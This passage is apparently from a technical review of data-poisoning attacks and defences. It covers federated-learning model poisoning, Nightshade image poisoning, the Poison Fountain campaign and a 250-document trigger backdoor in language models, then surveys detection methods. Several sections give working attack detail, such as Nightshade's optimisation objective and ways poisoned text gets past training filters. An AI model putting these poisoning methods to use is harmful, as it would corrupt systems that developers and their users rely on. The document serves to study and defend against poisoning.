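All of this assumes that the company running the system can keep out fake participants. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) reject that assumption in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Their attacker runs software on a laptop that imitates Android phones, each of which joins as a new participant, without breaking into anything.

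They also explain why earlier attacks often lost their effect. Fang and colleagues' attack pushes against the direction in which the model would otherwise change next, so the attack's own direction shifts as training goes on. In the first 1,000 or so rounds of a test on MNIST, about 10% of the signs in the false updates flipped from one round to the next, and the error rate was high. Later, more than 40% flipped, so each round partly undid the damage of the one before, and the model recovered.

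In PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, the attacker picks a random direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and never changes it. A robust aggregation rule may remove almost all of her influence in each round, but what remains adds up because it always pushes the same way. At regular intervals, she checks what fraction of the shared model's parameters has moved in her chosen directions over the past 50 rounds. About half would do so by chance. If the fraction isn't clearly above half, the server is probably filtering out her updates, so she makes them smaller.

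In one study, an attacker added 240 fake participants to 1,200 genuine ones, and the server picked 10% of participants for each round. Across five datasets, and with eight defences as well as plain averaging, the attack raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model was little better than random guessing, or worse. A network that has moved so far in a random direction almost certainly no longer fits the training data either. A server could look for participants whose updates always have the same signs, but the attack still worked when the attacker flipped a few signs at random in each round.

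PoisonedFL shows that an attack can succeed without inside knowledge, but not that it can succeed with few fake participants. In a system with 1,200 users, 240 fake phones cost little. In one with a billion users, the same proportion would be 200 million, and the company would have to miss all of them. Whether such an attack is practical therefore depends largely on the size of the system and how well the server can detect fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

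### Recent comparisons

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions, so their results are easier to compare than those from papers that each test their own method. The table shows average accuracy under false-update attacks when participants send one gradient per round. "Similar data" means that all participants have the same mix of classes, and "different data" means that the mix varies between participants.

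| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

When participants' data differed, Krum did worse than plain averaging on both datasets, and the trimmed mean did worse on MNIST. A rule that rejects unusual updates also rejects updates from honest participants with unusual data.

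FLTrust did best in every column because it doesn't depend on a majority. The server trains on a small trusted set of its own and gives each participant a weight based on the angle between her update and the server's:

weight = max(0, cos(u_i, u_server))

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's, and it rescales the others to the length of the server's update, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one. However, the server needs clean data similar to the participants' own. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that collecting such data goes against the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. FLTrust was also among the eight defences that PoisonedFL defeated.

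The crudest attacks did surprisingly well in this comparison. Random noise reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.3%, about the same as Fang and colleagues' attack (50.5%), and reversing the signs of an honest update reduced it to 54.2%. These averages include results against defences that crude attacks defeat easily. Attacks designed to avoid detection have to stay close to honest updates, which limits the harm they can do in any one round.

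Two newer papers drop assumptions made in earlier work. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack whose malicious participants don't coordinate, unlike the devices in Fang and colleagues' attack, which send near-identical updates to support one another. *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a defence that groups similar updates and is meant to handle attackers who change their behaviour during training.

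## Corrupted web text and images aimed at large generative models

Companies train language models and image generators largely on material from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison them. The attacker needs no access to the training process, but she has little control over it and can't know whether a crawler (a program that collects web pages) will copy her page, whether the company will keep it, or how much clean material will dilute it.

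A generative model has no single accuracy figure, so researchers measure general damage to a language model by its loss when predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in clean held-out text, or by its scores on standard tests. For image generators, they measure how realistic the pictures are and how well they match the prompt.

### Nightshade and image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for people who don't want AI companies to train on their pictures. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but companies can ignore the request, and the owner can't reliably tell when they do. The researchers want poisoned pictures to provide "a strong disincentive against unauthorized data training".

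Nightshade works because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has 600 million captioned images, but over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. To corrupt what a model learns about dogs, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and similar animals.

The simplest way is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tried this on a generator trained from scratch on a million captioned images. With 500 mismatched pairs per attacked concept, 77% of the pictures it drew of that concept were wrong, and with 1,000 pairs 92% were. However, software that checks captions against pictures catches most such pairs. Nightshade hides the mismatch as follows:

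1. Choose ordinary dog pictures whose captions are clearly about dogs.
2. Use an openly available image generator to make typical pictures of cats.
3. Alter each dog picture slightly until the generator's feature extractor, which converts images into the numbers the model trains on, gives nearly the same output as for a cat.

In the third step, the tool minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(0, d(δ) − p)

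Here x is the dog picture, δ the alteration, a the cat picture and F the feature extractor. The second term, weighted by α, penalises the alteration only if its visible size, d(δ), exceeds a limit p. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, so this is a clean-label attack. The poisoned pictures also produce gradients that point in the same direction, while real dog pictures vary so much that their gradients partly cancel.

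About 100 altered pictures were usually enough to spoil one concept in SD-XL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model. The poisoned model drew that concept wrongly 85% of the time and closely related concepts 76% of the time. A single attack did no general damage, since the model drew nearly 2,000 unrelated concepts wrongly 5% of the time, no more often than a clean model did.

The figure of 100 also depends on the number of clean images used in training. Shan and colleagues gave SD-XL only 100,000 new clean images during the attack (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). For the generator trained from scratch, the number of altered images needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept as that number grew. LAION-Aesthetic has about 620,000 images related to dragons. If the same ratio held for a model trained on the whole set, spoiling "dragon" would take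 over 12,000 altered images.

Attacking many concepts at once, with 100 pictures for each, caused general damage. The table gives two standard scores. The alignment score measures how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better), and FID measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better).

| Concepts attacked | SD-XL, alignment | SD-XL, FID | Trained from scratch, alignment | Trained from scratch, FID |
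|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Output of pure random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 | 0.20 | 49.4 |

This is direct evidence that altered images can ruin a generator, but the number of images is no longer small. Attacking 500 concepts takes 50,000 images, which is about 5% of the training set for the model trained from scratch and a third of the training set for SD-XL. In a dataset of 600 million images, 5% would be about 30 million.

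The test prompts were 20,000 descriptions of everyday scenes. Some probably named an attacked concept, which would explain part of the drop but not all of it, because pictures of a seashell, an unattacked concept, also got worse. Shan and colleagues suggest that the poison damages the part of the model that connects words to regions of a picture. They don't report how well the damaged models fitted their training data. A single attack seems closer to overfitting, since the model learns a false association from the altered pictures, but a model that produces near-noise has probably stopped fitting the clean pictures too.

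A poisoned generative model can still score well on image quality. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed how often pairs of features appeared together in generated images. Each feature remained as common as before, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality, hardly changed.

### Poison Fountain and language models

Poison Fountain has a more hostile aim than Nightshade. In their statement of purpose, its members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and say they want to damage such systems. Futurism reported the project's launch in January 2026 and cited a source quoted by The Register, who said its members work for major US AI companies.

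Poison Fountain runs a server that generates faulty code and text on request. Owners of other websites set up their servers to recognise AI crawlers and pass the crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, so the crawlers receive poisoned pages from what look like ordinary sites. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that the developer had published instructions for several common types of web server and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Participating websites get each new version automatically.

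Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people check 322 of them. The checkers found at least one defect in 68%, most often broken logic. About 58% of the code samples misused a real programming interface, and about 42% of the text samples stated an invented fact. In one example, valid code had two branches swapped. The checkers found no defect in the other 32% of samples, so a model might even learn something useful from those.

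Some of this material has reached public collections. Common Crawl, a large web archive that many developers use, contained 564 distinct documents from three sites that ran Poison Fountain or a crawler tarpit. A tarpit is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training set. These numbers are tiny for web-scale data, but the search covered only three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit.

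The study measured what Poison Fountain produces and where it goes. It didn't train a model on the output, so the effect on a model's general ability is still unknown.

### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could make language models produce gibberish, but only after a trigger phrase. This makes the attack a backdoor, so the study, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, doesn't show that a few hundred pages are enough to make a model generalise badly.

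Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40.

The researchers tested each model by giving it the openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model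 and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models still wrote coherent text, as they must for a backdoor to stay hidden. Souly and colleagues also trained another model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used five batches of 1,024 poisoned samples each, about 20 times the 250 samples in the main experiment. The model still lost almost no general ability. Its score fell by one percentage point on one of eight standard tests and changed by 0.6 points or less on the other seven.

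A further experiment shows why such tests need a clean comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95% on a set of easy science questions. It scored 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples instead. The fine-tuning itself had caused the drop, partly by making the model worse at answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

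Other papers sometimes blur the distinction between a backdoor and general damage. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier version of the gibberish attack as an attempt to impair a model's overall functionality. But in that version too, the model was meant to behave normally unless its input contained the trigger.

### Raising the share of bad text

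Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on increasing shares of corrupted text, and test them all on clean text, to find out whether it lowers general ability. The closest experiments use random noise. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) compares a language model trained on clean text with models trained on data containing 1% or more random noise. The models trained with noise predicted the next token better than the clean model on arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles.

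*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) uses a similar design. It adds controlled amounts of corruption to C4, a relatively clean web collection, and trains models with 160 million parameters at several noise levels, with a further test at one billion parameters. The main measure is loss on clean held-out text. To counter the noise, the paper first trains the model on artificial strings of matching brackets.

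Random noise may do little harm because a model can easily tell it apart from real text. After a few meaningless tokens, the best prediction is more meaningless tokens, and the model can learn this without changing what it predicts elsewhere. The trigger in Souly and colleagues' attack gives the model a similar cue.

Poison Fountain's output gives no such cue, because it reads like ordinary documentation. A model can't easily separate the text's errors from what it learns about real code, so each document could do more harm than a page of noise. But most of a faulty program may still be correct, and independent errors can partly cancel out, as random wrong labels did in the random forest. Neither noise experiment tested fluent text with deliberate errors, so they don't show which effect is larger.

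### What survives collection and filtering

Most poisoned text never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They simulated the attack on archived pages, to avoid harming real sites. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry poison into the training set was therefore

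0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the training set, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which over 6,000 would have comments. Automated software makes this feasible. Even with ordinary comments, only 7.2% of pages passed the filters, so the filters were mostly rejecting poor pages rather than recognising poison.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this test. It would probably do little against Poison Fountain either, since 98% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique.

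Filters that check a document's form can miss errors in its content. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, not web pages, so someone must first upload the poisoned code there, which a tool called Slopinator already does. For tarpit text, adding a full stop to the end of every paragraph raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

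Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about companies and products. A rewriting model may well improve the wording of a false statement without correcting it.

Nightshade's developers tested defences against their own attack. Removing the images with the highest training loss lowered the attack's success by less than five percentage points, because over half the poison remained. Replacing every caption with a computer-generated one lowered it by less than six points. However, Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which protections like Nightshade weakened when trainers adapted to them or enlarged the images first.

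### What later training removes

Further training on clean data often weakens the effect of poisoning, but the results vary. Graf and colleagues trained language models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models did.

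| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. These figures are for a planted preference, so they don't show how quickly a model would recover from a general loss of ability.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers removed almost all of it from Pythia. That test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct. Nightshade lasted longer, and an attack on Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 altered pictures still succeeded 84% of the time after the model was trained on another 200,000 clean images.

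### Protection, protest and collateral harm

No public evidence shows that Nightshade, Poison Fountain or any similar campaign has lowered the general ability of a deployed model. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens. However, companies might not disclose an attack, especially if they noticed the damage in testing and went back to an earlier version of the model.

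People have planted individual false claims in chatbots' answers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They had probably found the page through a web search, since that is too soon for retraining. The false page misled them about one obscure subject without making them worse at anything else.

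Supporters of poisoning can argue that website owners have few other ways to protect themselves. LWN explains that modern scrapers use real browsers and home internet connections, so they are hard to tell from human visitors. It describes iocaine, a tarpit, as a last resort. A tarpit wastes the crawler's time, so it can help a website owner even if it never harms a model.

Nightshade can also succeed without harming a model. If a company detects and discards the altered pictures, it no longer trains on them, which is what their owners wanted. The same outcome would be a failure for Poison Fountain, because its makers want the models to get worse.

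Others defend poisoning as a form of protest. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, cites an article on whether poisoning is a new kind of civil disobedience, but finds it hard to see it as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. A protester who damages a model also affects users who had no say in how the company collected its data.

Poisoning may also harm developers it was not aimed at. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies filter their data, while narrower models used in hospitals, banks and government are more exposed. Even rare errors in such models can be dangerous. Vectra AI cites a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors.

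Graf and colleagues add languages with little online text and developers of open models to those at risk. Poison can more easily make up a large share of the text available in such languages. Open-model developers often publish their data sources and filters, so an attacker can test poison against the same filters before releasing it. Many also rely on Common Crawl, where Zhang and colleagues found Poison Fountain's output.

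## Detecting and removing poisoned data

An engineer who suspects poisoning needs to find out whether the model performs worse than it should and, if so, which training data made it worse. Testing the model on clean data can often answer the first question. The second is harder because the engineer has to judge individual examples, and an attacker can choose examples that look ordinary.

### Checking whether the model has got worse

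With a clean held-out set, an engineer can measure two of the three accuracies from the opening section straight away. To estimate the third, accuracy against the true labels, the engineer can have people relabel a random sample of the training set. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 60 wrong ones. Relabelling can't detect altered images, because their labels are correct. To check those, the engineer needs the original images.

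Learning curves, which plot accuracy after every epoch, also show when accuracy changes. If held-out accuracy peaks early and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising, the network may be memorising wrong labels, as Baygorrea and Gomes's network did. With unlearnable images, training accuracy climbs to nearly 100% while held-out accuracy stays low. If both curves stay flat, many of the network's units may be dead.

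Ordinary mistakes produce the same curves. If a bug scales the pixel values differently in training and testing, the model can score almost perfectly in training and fail on new images, as it does with unlearnable data. A shift in the data can have the same effect, for example when the training photographs were taken in summer and the test photographs in winter.

An engineer can narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy by changing one thing at a time. If accuracy recovers when the engineer trains on last month's data with the current code, the fault is in the new data. If it recovers with the new data and a fresh copy of the code, the fault is in the code or the random settings. Neither test shows whether someone caused the fault deliberately.

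### Damage that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy can stay normal while a model misclassifies almost every example of a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2025), Dahme trained a network to identify vehicles from sounds recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. About 84% of the roughly 9,600 clips were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. Relabelling 48 truck clips (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% with and without the attack.

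Those 48 clips were about 26% of the trucks in the training set. Trucks are so rare that misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for another, would reveal the problem immediately. It is less useful for detecting small changes, because fewer than 80 truck clips were left for validation and testing.

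Dahme doesn't report how many trucks the clean network recognised, and a classifier that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%. Since the attacks didn't lower overall accuracy, the clean network may already have been misclassifying many trucks. The largest attack also supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, but only about 182 truck clips were available for training.

A model can also do well on clean test data and fail when the inputs are slightly noisy. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), make small alterations to the training images that are meant to have this effect. They first train a network on the original and altered images together. They then hold the network fixed, adjust each alteration δ to minimise the expression below, and repeat both steps:

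loss(f(x + δ), y) − ‖Hv‖²

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the parameters, and v is a unit vector. A large ‖Hv‖ means the loss curves sharply around the image, so a small change to the image can raise the loss a lot.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ResNet-18 scored 72% whether trained on clean or poisoned images. But poisoning reduced the smallest change that would fool it, averaged over the validation images, from 0.28% to 0.09% of an image's magnitude. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of VGG16, an older network, fell from 89% to 75%. With random (Gaussian) noise added to the test images, the poisoned VGG16 scored 45% and the clean one 80%. He et al. mention fog and rain as possible dangers for self-driving cars, but tested only artificial noise. An engineer can look for this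 kind of damage by also scoring the model on noisy copies of the held-out data.

### Training with and without an example

To find out whether one example does harm, an engineer can train with and without it. Nelson and colleagues, who disabled SpamBayes with dictionary messages, also proposed a defence of this kind, called reject on negative impact (RONI). It handles each new message as follows:

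1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times, and reject the new message if the average harm is too large.

In a test with seven versions of the dictionary attack, RONI rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding an attack message made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced the number recognised by more than 4.4.

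The harm is easy to measure because a dictionary message changes the score of every word it contains and is one of only 21 messages in the training set. RONI failed against messages designed to block one particular future email, because these hardly affect the validation messages. It also relies on the existing mail being mostly clean. When many poisoned examples each do a little harm, the effect of any one of them can be too small to distinguish from random variation between trials.

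### Influence functions

Retraining a large model once for every example usually takes too much computing, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If training has reached a minimum, leaving out example i changes the parameters by approximately

H⁻¹ ∇loss(x_i, y_i, w)

H is again the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the parameters, but with the loss now summed over all examples. In the regression with three good points and (4, −4), the slope is −0.07, H is 30 and the bad point's gradient is 14.9. The formula therefore predicts that removing the bad point will raise the slope by 0.50, but the slope actually rises by 1.07.

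The estimate is too low because removing the point also changes H. For least squares, dividing by one minus the point's leverage corrects this exactly: 0.50 / (1 − 0.53) = 1.07. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied the same kind of correction to logistic regression on images, text and sound. The ordinary estimates were too low mainly when the model had at least about as many parameters as examples. In one test they added to the training set a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck". The ordinary formula underestimated how much the picture had changed the model, and the corrected formula gave a close estimate.

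Engineers without clean test data can use self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. Self-influence tends to be high for a wrong label because the other examples don't support that label. In the regression, the bad point's loss is only 1.4 times that of (3, 3), the point with the next-highest loss, but its self-influence is 2.4 times as high. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used self-influence to decide which of 4,147 emails to check for wrong labels. They repaired the dataset with fewer checks than when they checked the emails with the highest loss first.

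Influence scores work well on random errors. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), checking only 20% of the images in a sample of MNIST, chosen using a closely related score, found over 80% of the wrong labels. Results on deliberate poison vary more. *IF-CPS* (2026) tested influence scores on examples that teach software to control machines such as drones and heating systems. Using the scores to choose which 30% of the data to discard removed 12 to 20 of the 20 poisoned examples, depending on the task, whereas discarding 30% at random would have removed about six.

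The choice of what to measure can determine whether a detection method works. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a method called TracIn found about 50% of the poisoned examples when it used the loss on the model's response, but only 11% when it used the loss on the model's explanation, close to the 10.5% that random selection found.

Duplicate poisoned points can also make each other harder to detect. With two copies of (4, −4) in the regression, the slope is −0.39. Removing one raises the slope only to −0.07, so each copy looks much less harmful than the pair. In distributed training, a participant can manipulate these scores without lowering the model's accuracy, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026).

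### TRIM

TRIM, a defence for linear regression, looks for a large group of points that one line can fit well, instead of judging points one at a time. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for a training set with n clean points and p poisoned ones:

1. Pick n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the error on all n + p points, and keep the n points with the smallest errors.
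3. Fit the model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

The engineer has to know or guess p, and clean points must outnumber poisoned ones. Some poisoned points may remain in the final set, but only those close to the fitted model, which should do little harm.

TRIM can stop at a bad answer, as the regression with (4, −4) shows. Of the four possible starting sets of three points, two lead to the three good points and the correct slope of 1. The other two end with (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, −4), and a slope of −0.52, because the bad point pulls the line so far that (3, 3) has the largest error. Running TRIM from several starting sets and keeping the answer with the lowest loss would avoid the mistake here.

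TRIM did much better on real data, in tests on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices with up to 20% poison. In one attack on ridge regression, the squared error on house prices rose to about 60 times its normal level. TRIM kept the error within 1% of normal. RANSAC, an older method that fits random subsets of the data, reduced the error to 4.7 times normal. RONI raised it to 71 times, and Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, raised it to almost 200 times. These methods failed because the poisoned points resembled the clean ones.

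Poisoning even a simple model can have serious consequences. In a LASSO model predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, a 20% poisoning rate changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139%.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, with one poisoned point for every five clean ones, the squared error on at least 80% of the clean points is at most 1.25 times the normal training loss. But the proof applies to the best possible set of n points, which TRIM may not find. They also didn't design their attacks to get past TRIM, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later designed attacks against defences of this kind.

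### Attacks that pass outlier filters

An outlier filter removes unusual examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to pass five such filters at once.

| Filter | Points it removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the average of their class | It stays just inside the limit |
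| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | It stays just inside the limit |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | It fits the bad model that the attacker is aiming for |
| Subspace | Those that stick out from the few directions in which most of the data vary | It forms clusters, which help to determine those directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It forms clusters, so its neighbours are also poison |

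The distance and slab limits depend on class averages, which a few per cent of poison can hardly change, so the attacker can calculate the limits in advance from the clean data. To pass the loss filter, she chooses a bad model to aim for, as in Suya and colleagues' attack, and uses only points with a low loss under that model.

An attack can be just as effective when its poisoned points are clustered. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, copies of two points can do as much harm as any more varied set of poisoned points, provided the filter's limits are fixed and have a suitable shape. If the defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

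The tests used linear SVMs. The attacker added 3% poisoned data and the defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. But error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed. Both new techniques, clusters and a target model, made the attacks stronger. Without clusters, the attack raised the Enron error to no more than 11% under the loss and subspace filters, and without a target model, it raised the error to only 10% under the loss filter.

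The attacker knew the training data, the test data and the strength of regularisation. Without the test data, the strongest attack still raised the error on the Enron data to 19%. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender trained with a different loss or method from the one the attacker expected, so keeping those details secret may help. The attacks were weaker on the dog and fish images and on the digits 1 and 7. Koh and colleagues didn't test neural networks.

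Stronger regularisation generally hurt a defender using the distance filter. This suggests underfitting, because a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the opposite, but their defender had no outlier filter. Penalties may help most against extreme points, which the distance filter has already removed.

### Using known poison to find more

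A filter can compare data with a trusted set, but such a set is difficult to build. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made one detector do worse than guessing.

SAGE uses a small set of examples that experts have identified as either clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10 this means 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 converts every image into a list of features, and SAGE gives each unchecked image x the score

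Σ g_j exp(τ · sim(x, x_j)) / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, x_j))

The sums run over the 22 checked images x_j. The value g_j is 1 if x_j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The function sim is the cosine similarity between the features of x and x_j, and τ sets how much the most similar images count. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and removed no more than 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. When the verified clean examples didn't cover all classes evenly, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

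In one set of tests, accuracy was about five percentage points lower after cleaning than without a defence. The removals probably don't explain the drop, since accuracy was about as low with another defence that removed only about 200 images.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on targeted attacks and backdoors in which every label was correct. They didn't test any availability attack, so the results don't show whether SAGE can protect a model's general accuracy. It is unlikely to help against flipped labels, because its score ignores labels and a truck labelled "car" would score the same as one labelled "truck". With unlearnable data, there may be no clean images to verify. Han and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about SAGE and make their poisoned images less alike. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combine several types, such as images and text. The filter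 looks for the shared effect that poisoned examples need to have on a model, and it too deals with attacks that have a specific target.

### Which checks reveal which attacks

Few studies have tested these checks on every kind of attack, so the table is partly inferred from how the attacks work. "Clean test set" means held-out data that the attacker couldn't alter.

| Case | Checks likely to reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
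|---|---|---|
| Added bad examples | Clean test set; RONI for dictionary spam; TRIM for linear regression | Outlier filters, if the attacker designs the poison to pass them |
| Choice of regularisation | Comparing the λ chosen on trusted data with the λ chosen on all the data | Cross-validation on the poisoned data |
| Data order | Learning curves; a log of the batches | Any inspection of the examples |
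| Starting weights | Training accuracy, if units are dead; the share of negative weights in each unit | The mean and histogram of the weights; any inspection of the examples |
| Unlearnable images | Clean test set | Training accuracy; validation images with the same alterations; inspection by eye |
| Malicious updates in federated learning | Clean test set on the server, scored every round | Filters that need to see the participants' data |
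| Corrupted web data | Tests on the affected subjects; fact-checking a sample | Deduplication; filters that check only a document's form |
| Flipped labels in a rare class | Confusion matrix | Overall accuracy |
| Deferred poisoning | Accuracy on noisy copies of the test set | Accuracy on clean inputs, in some cases |

An engineer who detects an attack can't always repair the data. Testing on clean data will show that unlearnable images have ruined a model, but if every image carries the noise, there are no clean images to keep. The engineer then has to use countermeasures such as compression. In federated learning, the server can't delete examples it never sees, so it relies on robust aggregation.

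### Provenance and access control

Some defences don't require anyone to recognise poison. Provenance records show where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Dahme proposes computing a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, from each clip's identifier, label and files. A Merkle tree then combines the hashes in pairs and keeps combining the results until one hash remains for the whole dataset. If the engineer signs that hash and the training program checks it, a later change to even one label will stop the training run. Checking a single clip out of 9,600 takes about 14 hashes.

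The same idea helps with datasets that list images by web address. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image collection, by buying expired web domains. If the dataset's makers record a hash of each image when they first list it, anyone who downloads the image later can check whether it has changed.

Records also make it easier to remove bad data. An engineer who knows the source and arrival time of every example can discard everything from a compromised account without examining each example. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method that uses arrival times to remove bad data, on the assumption that an attack affects only short periods in a long record.

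Access control limits who can change labels, training code and starting weights, and keeps the trusted set away from people who supply training data. These measures work best against tampering inside an organisation. A signature can't show that a label was right when someone first entered it, and a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers. A hash also won't expose an unlearnable photograph if the owner altered it before posting it.

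## Provable limits on the damage

Koh and colleagues showed that an outlier filter that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. A proof called a certificate can cover even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within a stated limit on poisoning. It guarantees that a prediction won't change, or that an error rate won't rise above some figure. Other proofs establish a minimum error that no training method can be guaranteed to beat.

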